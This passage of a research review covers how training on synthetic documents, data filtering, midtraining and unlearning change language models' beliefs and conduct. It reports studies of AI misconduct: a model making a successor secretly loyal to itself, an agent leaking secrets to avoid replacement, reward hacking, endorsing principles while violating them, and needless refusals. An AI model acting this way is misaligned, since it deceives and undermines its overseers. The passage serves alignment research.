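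Open Character Training is harder to interpret. It made the model defend false claims as often as emergent misalignment did, but moved the probe less than half as far. The trained model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original, which suggests that more than its voice changed. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that behaviour and probes can each mislead when used alone. However, the two measures agreed to some extent on individual statements. Models with fine-tuned personas were about 7% likely to defend a statement with a low probe score and 27% likely to defend one with a high score.

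A developer who uses an old probe on a retrained model could mistake a rotated truth direction for a changed belief. In this experiment, emergent misalignment had rotated the model's truth direction so far that the old and new directions had a cosine of about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each retrained model, although the original probe gave similar or larger shifts.

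### Believing, or playing a believer?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing a believer well, since both would use the claim in calculations and defend it in an argument.

Slocum and colleagues tried to answer this question by instructing a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on synthetic documents did much better under the same instruction.

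They then made the pretence part of the training, using conversations that opened with an instruction to treat a false story as true. Once they removed the instruction, the model went back to the truth. By contrast, putting a warning on each synthetic document that its contents were false weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods but made little difference to the others, even though the model could recognise, when asked, that the documents were untrustworthy. Apparently a model can learn a falsehood as part of a role and set it aside later, but labelling the documents as false is not enough to make it do so.

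These experiments show that synthetic documents affect a model differently than a simple instruction to pretend does. They do not rule out the possibility that the model is still playing a role and has learned to keep playing it even when someone tells it to reflect.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use a stricter definition of belief in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in its reasoning. Before this training, the model often went along with a false fact but nearly always said it came from the prompt, and it scored 9% on simple questions about new facts. After training on documents about 10,000 other facts, it scored 86%.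 The new beliefs still held up less well when challenged than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning.

They also looked for signs of hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the activations in a middle layer into words the model is inclined to produce. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up often. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This supports the view that the model had stopped treating the fact as false. However, the training also made these words less common for false statements outside the tag, so it may have partly suppressed the signal the lens is meant to detect.

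When Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, it mentioned the prompt less and its belief score rose. They warn that the model may have learned only not to mention its source, so the score became a less reliable measure of belief.

Wang and colleagues suggest an even harder test for future work, which is to train the model to tell implanted claims from true ones and see whether it still fails. This training would strongly push a model that was only pretending to believe the claims to stop pretending. But no finite set of tests can rule out a model that never stops pretending. Interpretationists attribute beliefs because they predict behaviour, so they would say that a model that acts as a believer in every possible situation has the belief. In practice, researchers then need to look for situations in which the model stops acting as a believer.

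### The tests that a claim of belief change should pass

Suppose a developer says the hiring model now believes groups A and B do equally well. Equal interview rates would be far too little evidence for this. The claim should pass the following tests.

1. Ask for the belief in many forms, including reworded and negated statements, numerical probabilities, and decisions with different thresholds. A single estimate should explain most of the answers.
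2. Set tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. The model could estimate how many recruits from each group will pass their probation, or how much extra training a new team will need. A model that has only learned to say the right sentence may fall back on its old estimate.
3. Challenge the model, ask it to criticise the claim, and give it time to reason. Compare the results with how well it defends settled truths and unrelated falsehoods, since some models give in to almost any objection.
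4. Take away any instruction or persona that supports the belief. Check, too, whether the model's reasoning treats the claim as knowledge or as a rule that it has to follow.
5. Read the activations with a truth probe trained on other subjects and refitted to the changed model. The probe should also work on common misconceptions and on truths that people rarely write down, because these show whether it is tracking truth or familiarity. If the developer has changed several beliefs, a probe trained on some of them can look for signs of disbelief in the rest.
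6. Steer the activations so that the model represents the claim as false. If its estimates and decisions do not change, the representation that the probe found may have no influence on them.
7. Check that neighbouring beliefs have stayed accurate. Sutradhar and Roger found that synthetic document finetuning on a single fact made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, damage that a test about the implanted fact alone would miss.
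8. Keep all these tests out of training. If the developer rewards the model for passing one of them, a pass may show only that the model has learned what the test looks for.

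## Does changing the training data change what a model believes and does?

Synthetic document finetuning gives an already trained model a belief by adding text. Before pretraining, a developer can also remove text that would teach the model an unwanted belief. Removing text works quite well for keeping a model from learning and using detailed technical knowledge, but rather badly for preventing habits such as toxic speech.

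### Removing a body of knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out specialist biology that someone could misuse. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text with that material removed.

The filter had two stages. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two specialist terms, and a small classifier then selected which of those to drop. More than 90% of documents weren't flagged and needed no further checks, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

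The filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject when tested in a way that kept them from comparing the possible answers. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and received a safeguard afterwards.

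The safeguard was circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes sensitive text. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, but the same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive topic. This is consistent with filtering preventing a belief from forming and circuit breaking mostly blocking access to it.

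The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models answered well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and use it. Circuit breaking did stop models from using supplied information, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood retraining together with a prompt that supplied the information.

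Even if its training data is filtered, the hiring model can form the generalisation about group B when the employer's prompt includes last year's performance ratings, broken down by group. A developer who needs the model to ignore such figures also has to change its decision rule.

Two other groups found that filtering works on technical knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about weapons. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of very different sizes and found that filtering was more effective on larger models.

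### What a filter misses and what it takes with it

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's classifier had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%.

Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of a million contain the unwanted material. A filter that catches 98% of them removes 9,800 and misses 200. If only 44% of the documents it removes contain the material, it also removes about 12,500 harmless ones.

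The 200 missed documents may matter more than we would expect from so few, because larger models learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues studied the effect of missed documents with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish stood in for the unwanted knowledge. The model learned very little Spanish when the filter caught every Spanish story, but its Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a small share of them.

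Filtering can also remove harmless documents, which matters particularly for objectionable patterns. A filter for claims about group B's performance at work will tend to catch articles that refute those claims, court rulings on discrimination, and research on why the ratings were biased. A model trained on the remaining data could know less about both the stereotype and what is wrong with it.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, and got the same reduction in medical ability with less loss of other abilities. Shilov and colleagues kept the documents but controlled where the model stored what it learned from them. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, let the flagged documents adjust only the weights in that part, and set those weights to zero after training. When the unwanted material was Spanish stories, the ones that the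 labels had missed also adjusted mainly the reserved part, so labelling errors did less damage than with filtering. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, but general learning took about 6% more computing.

All these experiments concern subjects that a classifier can recognise. Stereotypes are often harder to find, because no single document needs to state them. A model can learn to expect a nurse to be a woman from a million sentences that each mention one nurse, all of which may be true. Filtering out those sentences would also remove most of what the model could learn about nurses.

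O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. They suggest this partly to explain why other researchers had found that filtering toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text.

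### Why some toxic text can help

Li and colleagues added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean text from C4, with 4chan posts added to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They expected the added posts to make the base model more toxic but its toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

The idea depends on how a model fits many concepts into a limited space. Olmo-1B's layers have 1,024 dimensions, so there is room for only that many directions at right angles to one another, and the model has to represent far more concepts. Some directions therefore lie close together. Li and colleagues call a concept entangled to the extent that its direction lies close to that of another concept:

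Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions, and E ranges from 0, for a concept with no entanglement, to 1.

Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. If a developer pushes the activations 10 units away from toxicity, the activations also move 8 units away from informality, and the model becomes more formal as well as less toxic. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, they would move only 1 unit away from informality, so the developer could push much harder before the model became equally formal.

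To see what determines entanglement, Li and colleagues first trained a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Some pair of directions must then have an absolute cosine of at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The average entanglement was around 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of them. Toxicity is a rare pattern in clean text.

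The results from Olmo-1B fit this account. Probes for toxicity were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan than on the one trained on clean text alone. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more of the model's attention heads reached high accuracy, which matters because the researchers steered only the 30 most accurate of its 384 heads. Of the 50 tokens closest to the probe's direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan, compared with about 6 in the other.

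The researchers then steered both kinds of model away from toxicity as the models continued texts about 13 demographic groups. An automatic tool scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also shows each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
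| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Strong steering, however, reduced the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, despite the cleaner direction. On a second set of prompts, chosen to provoke toxic replies, the 4chan model's advantage under steering was smaller but remained at every strength.

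The benefit peaked when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The size of the benefit also depended on the training method. Preference training brought toxicity down to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10% 4chan data, whereas supervised fine-tuning left the two models almost level, at 39.3 and 37.6.

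Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, which seems too strong. They studied one small model, one concept and two sources of text, and 4chan is an extremely concentrated source of abuse. Because they held the amount of clean text constant, the models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. They warn that other developers would have to find the best share of toxic text by experiment.

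The result also concerns recognition and action more than belief. Reading abuse gave the model a clearer concept of abuse, which an action-level intervention then used to suppress abusive output. This approach suits toxic speech, but it is less clear that it would suit false generalisations. Text that asserts a stereotype might give the model a clearer concept of the stereotype, but it might also teach the model that the stereotype is true. Li and colleagues did not test for that.

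### Adding documents about how AI behaves

Adding text can go wrong too. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on their filter by adding specialist biology documents that a language model had rewritten to include false information. This barely helped, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test. They also point out that they altered each document separately, so the falsehoods did not form a coherent story, unlike those of Wang and colleagues.

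Documents about AI systems have worked better, perhaps because they don't have to contradict anything else in the training data. Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on unfiltered text, and the second on text from which a blocklist had removed most material about AI. The third and fourth were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

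The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The second action is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations for each of 2,671 scenarios, which were based on articles and podcasts. They generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

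| Training data | Scenarios covered by documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. The added documents often described an AI considering the misaligned action and explaining why it rejects it, so the model learned about the action together with the reasons against it. The filtered data contained very little about AI systems in such situations.

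The bad examples had a weak effect, which did not extend to the textbook scenarios. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The 9% is much harder to explain as guessing, although the tests were multiple-choice questions, and the models were too small for more realistic tests.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the unfiltered model but worse than the one trained on well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues compare this to the 4chan result, in that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training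 to target. Timing seems to matter, because some of the harm lasted when they added documents about misbehaving AI later in training.

Good examples also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, these models kept most of the benefit and made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on the examples throughout. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, but pretraining was too expensive to repeat to see how much of the drop was due to chance.

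### How far the effect reaches

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues tried the same documents on a much more capable model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. They made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, the second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, without any safety training.

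On the scenarios that Tice and colleagues had used, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. The differences faded as the tests became less like the documents. In ordinary conversations, both versions trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one without, and on most tests the kind of document made no difference. The version trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the other version with extra documents did better on a test of blackmail. When the models acted as agents, using tools over several steps, they did not differ significantly on average.

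OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, which would help it learn good conduct later. This effect may matter more than any change in what the model expects of AI. They also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of document could work better.

Some evidence suggests that changing a model's training data changes what it believes and does. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) replaced stories about AI with documents that explain the principles a model should follow and the reasons for them, then trained the model on examples of good conduct in simple conversations. They tested the model as an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for instance, leaking company secrets. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced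 the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these reductions.

A smaller experiment in the same work shows that the documents gave a model a belief about why it had a preference, and that this belief determined how it extended the preference to new subjects. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second to favour pro-American political positions.

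In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of effect and showed that it breaks easily. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, which never mentions price, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

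On new assignments where the charter and the lowest price conflicted, the models usually did what their documents had described. Those trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on price chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk ignored the charter to save money, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

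In conversation, however, the model had changed little. It still knew the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as the model that obeyed them. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A developer who only asked these models about their principles would have missed the change.

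Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the training data included examples of five of the charter's seven rules but only documents about the other two. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents. For a smaller model, the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing a clerk applying them.

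The invented world is simple, and the researchers ran most versions only once, but the case is similar to the hiring model's. The documents and the examples work best when they agree. If the hiring model's developer added a library of documents on fair treatment, a few hundred decisions by biased managers in the later training data might be enough to override them, even while the model's answers still endorsed fairness.

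### Does behaviour follow belief?

In the charter experiment, a model kept its stated principles but changed its conduct. A model can also take on a new belief without changing its conduct. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, compares two ways of influencing a model. One is to train it on conversations in which a speaker states liberal or conservative beliefs, and the other is to train it on synthetic documents that present facts about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis.

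Training on the political conversations shifted the model's answers, though the effect weakened as questions moved further from politics. It also influenced the model's behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias. Training on the factual documents changed how the model spoke about the subjects they covered, but not how it handled loosely related questions or practical tasks. Stated preferences carried over to actions more readily than implanted facts did.

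One reason may be that a new belief changes a decision only if the decision depends on it. A model could learn that factory farms cause great suffering and still suggest the same recipes, because its decision rule gives the suffering no weight. A stated preference supplies that weight. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the conversations and the documents covered different subjects and the researchers tested them on different tasks.

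Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a more favourable result by training a model on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for instruction-tuning. Their documents promoted a value, whereas those in the ICML study implanted facts, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies' results. The test has 26 questions about how the model reasons, so a high score does not show that the model would act differently.

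Documents about the model itself also raise the question of whether the model takes on the belief or only learns what it is supposed to say. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this with about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false, such as an error about an obscure point of biochemistry, and adding that the claim is false. The model should repeat the error if it predicts how the character called Qwen3 would answer, but ignore it if it simply uses what it knows.

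After training, Qwen3-32B attributed the false belief to Qwen3, whatever name the prompt gave the model. When the prompt called it Qwen3, it also answered some questions as if the false claim were true, and it did so much less when the prompt called it Claude. It rarely did this with claims that could hurt the user, such as that eating laundry detergent capsules is safe. When the researchers put a sample of the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it still attributed the belief to Qwen3 but never answered as if the claim were true.

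The model mostly used its own knowledge and only partly behaved as the documents described. The researchers concede that it may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave that way. Even if it did, the result would matter to developers, because commercial assistants usually run with a similar prompt.

A model may adopt conduct described in its training documents more easily than beliefs described in them. Training on documents stating that Qwen3 refuses harmless questions about China made the model refuse more of them when it was called Qwen3. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had also found that training a model on documents about Claude exploiting loopholes in its training tasks made the model exploit such loopholes more often. Most of that change came within the first 59 million tokens, although the researchers listed the large volume of text as a limitation.

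### Changes that spread too far

A new belief is useful only if it changes related beliefs too, and it does not do so reliably. Teaching a Llama model with 3 billion weights a set of falsehoods about baking raised its estimates of the truth of claims that would follow from them by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 8 billion weights accepted the falsehoods too, but its estimates for the same claims hardly changed. The smaller model also changed its estimates of unrelated claims more than the larger one did. A developer could similarly find that the hiring model now accepts "both groups do equally well in this job" but still expects group B to need more supervision.

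Training on false documents can also damage a model's unrelated beliefs. In the Qwen3 experiments, training on one new fact made the model more confident about other facts it had never learned, but no more accurate. A developer who corrects a false generalisation with true documents avoids part of this risk, but perhaps not all of it, because earlier work found that training on true but unfamiliar information can also make models invent things.

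Training on true documents can also change how a model answers questions on other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning questions and answers about economics. Each answer was factually defensible and passed a moderation check, but the models shifted in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. A set of human resources policies had a similar effect, and advice on food safety made a model more likely to agree with users who held false beliefs about health.

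In the most extreme cases, the fine-tuned models endorsed political violence or a link between race and intelligence, subjects far from anything in the training examples. A developer who adds accurate accounts of how group B performs at work should therefore test the model on subjects those accounts never mention. Graham and colleagues found that a developer can get an early warning with little effort by putting a few of the documents in the model's prompt before fine-tuning and seeing which way its other answers move. This indicates the direction of the shift, but fine-tuning moves the answers considerably further.

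## Do fine-tuning and unlearning remove a concept or only suppress it?

A developer who starts with a finished model can no longer choose its pretraining data and has to train the model further instead. Further training can very quickly change what a model says, but it removes what the model learned in pretraining much more slowly, if at all.

### What preference training and unlearning optimise

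One common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which people prefer one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give the loss for DPO, which in simplified notation is:

loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), with r(y) = log(P(y)/P₀(y))

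Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other. P(y) is the probability that the model now gives the answer y, and P₀(y) is that probability before this training, so r is positive for an answer that has become more likely. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference.

Suppose a polite reply and an insult each start with a probability of 10%. Both values of r are 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the polite reply to 20% and lowers the insult to 1%, the loss falls to 0.05 (with β = 1). The formula uses only the probabilities of the two answers, so training rewards a model equally for forgetting how to insult people and for keeping the ability but not using it.

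Unlearning methods need a forget set, which contains texts on the unwanted subject, and usually a retain set, which contains texts that the model should still handle well. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a method called gradient difference, which minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Each term on the right is the model's average loss on one of the two sets. The loss on a single word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 6.9 for 0.1%. Because the forget-set term has a minus sign in front of it, training makes the model worse at predicting that set. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this can damage other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits this effect by comparing the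 model with its original version, as DPO does. Maximum entropy, another alternative, trains the model to treat every possible next word in the forget set as equally likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of outputs. It trains the model so that activations in chosen layers move towards a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set, but stay close to their original values when it reads text from the retain set. This interferes directly with how the model represents the subject, but only in the layers the developer picked.

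### What preference training does to toxic speech

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) was an early attempt to see what DPO changes inside a model. It attributed the drop in toxic output to weaker activation of a few "toxic neurons", which push the output towards insults. On this account, training bypassed the neurons but left them in place.

Yang and colleagues later found that these neurons explain only a small part of the effect. They gave four models prompts designed to provoke extremely toxic replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers set just the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their activation levels after DPO, the score fell only to 0.49. Across the four models, the toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect.

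The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the neurons of the same type. In each model, slightly more than half of them moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it closer, leaving a net reduction. Training hardly changed what each neuron contributes when it is active, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the versions before and after. The newer work therefore corrects the account of how DPO suppresses toxic speech but supports the conclusion that the means of producing it survive training.

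Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity more than DPO did by editing activations while the model ran, without changing any weights. In this case, preference training seems to work much like steering built into the weights. That may be roughly what a developer wants for toxic speech, because a moderation model still has to recognise an insult. It is less satisfactory for a false generalisation, which could still affect decisions that the preference pairs didn't cover.

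### Two timescales of forgetting

More training might eventually turn suppression into forgetting. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language so that they knew every rule a model had to learn.

The language has four levels of rules. At each level, a symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, so one symbol at the top becomes a sequence of 16 at the bottom. In the main experiment, each of 24 symbols had six interchangeable expansions, much as a speaker can say either "lift" or "elevator". The researchers trained small models on this language for a million steps and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. The fine-tuning did not penalise the other three.

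The deleted expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero, first at the lowest level and last at the top. The time this took grew with the level ℓ roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept. With k = 3, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

The researchers tested whether the models still understood the deleted expansions by replacing a kept expansion in a sequence with a deleted one of the same meaning and comparing the activations. The activations stayed almost identical long after the models had stopped producing the deleted expansions. The models could also predict the right continuation of a context full of deleted expansions. In the analogy, a model that had stopped writing "elevator" still treated it as another word for "lift".

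Both abilities did decline after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of data, so it moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random. If every step has size η, called the learning rate, then t steps in one direction cover a distance of ηt, while t steps in random directions cover only about η√t. Covering a distance of 100η therefore takes 100 steps in one direction but about 10,000 steps in random directions.

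If this explanation is right, cutting the learning rate η to a third should make a steady push take three times as long and random drift nine times as long. Across three learning rates, the time to suppress the output scaled as expected for a steady push, while the time to lose the representation scaled as expected for random drift. When the researchers removed the push against expansions that were already very unlikely, the representation still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause.

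Developers can influence how long a model keeps a representation without affecting how quickly it stops using it. When the researchers added a strong enough pull towards the original weights, the models stopped using the deleted expansions just as quickly but kept the representation throughout. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, could make the representation disappear sooner.

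Luo and colleagues also retrained the models on the full language to see how fast the deleted expansions came back. When retraining began after suppression but before the slow decay, the upper three levels returned much faster than an untrained network could learn them. When it began at the latest starting point, only the top level still returned faster, and the lower three took longer than in an untrained network. This comparison comes from a single run.

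A model with 34 million weights showed similar results when it was trained on mixed English and French text and then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before the hundredth step but lost its ability to represent coherent French only later. If French returned to the training data before that second loss, the model recovered it almost at once. The researchers got a similar result with English and Turkish, but in larger models for writing code they saw a delay between the two losses only in limited cases. They did not test reinforcement learning.

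For the hiring model, these results suggest that fine-tuning on fair decisions would change its decisions long before it changed the generalisation about group B. Training long enough to remove the generalisation would be a poor remedy, because random drift is untargeted and would presumably also degrade other knowledge that the fair decisions do not use.

### How much survives

Researchers have to use probes and behaviour to infer what remains in a large model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough for them to read the knowledge directly from the weights. Each two-layer network learned to recognise whether any of several logical conditions held, such as "A, B, C and D are all true". They treated each condition as a concept and erased one until the network never recognised it.

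They then trained the networks further on the other conditions only. In the main comparison, these shared no variables with the erased condition, so the new data could not teach a network to recognise it. Some networks had forgotten the condition through gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted examples. Within 60 passes through the data, 46% of these recognised the erased condition at least 80% of the time. A second method, which subtracts the weight change that learning the concept would cause, did worse, and 83% of those networks recovered. Both methods had barely altered the weights that encoded the condition. During recovery, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during erasure, which random drift would not explain.

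These networks are far simpler than a language model, but forgotten facts can also return in language models after training on other material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten fictitious authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Training on questions about other people, worded like the forgotten ones, brought back the forgotten names more than training on different questions about the same authors. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced this recovery. A developer who removes a stereotype using one template, such as "Members of group B are bad at...", may have suppressed mainly the template.

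*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) also used facts about fictitious authors, which a model could learn only from the experiment. The researchers taught a model these facts in one of five languages, trained it to answer "I don't know" about a few of the authors, and then asked about those authors in each language. Before unlearning, a version of Qwen2.5-7B taught in English answered 93% of the English questions correctly. Unlearning in English lowered this by 90 percentage points, but unlearning in German lowered it by only 17.

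Unlearning in one language could also lower a model's score in another language where it had scored much higher. A model taught in Turkish answered 99% of the questions in Turkish and only 11% in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The researchers think that the model represents questions from all five languages in a shared internal form, and that unlearning mainly interferes with turning that form into an answer. Activations changed in the later layers but hardly at all in the early and middle ones.

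They supported this with a measurement that involved no retraining. By shifting the activations in one direction while the model ran, they recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, Google's open model. They had computed the direction from other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing facts, which must still have been in the weights. They chose the strength of the shift that gave the greatest recovery, so these figures are upper estimates for their method.

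Traces of an ability can also survive when nearly all of it has gone. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the model received shuffled audio (25.4%). It recognized French as well as a model trained only on French.

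When the researchers trained both models on German, the one that had lost German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model. Swapping the two models' lowest layers, which process raw features of sound, reduced this advantage most, so the remaining trace of German was mostly in those layers. The advantage was modest compared with the almost immediate recovery in Luo's bilingual model. How much a model retains therefore varies a great deal, and a simple choice between "removed" and "suppressed" can hide this.

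### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned a subject may only suppress what it knows about that subject. Lee and colleagues tested this method under nearly ideal conditions. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's next-word probabilities until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle.

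The researchers also trained a network with random initial weights to reproduce the same model outputs, a method called distillation. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, so distillation had passed on the behaviour without the hidden ability. The three models gave nearly the same answers before they saw any Korean, so testing their ordinary outputs would not have revealed which one still had that ability.

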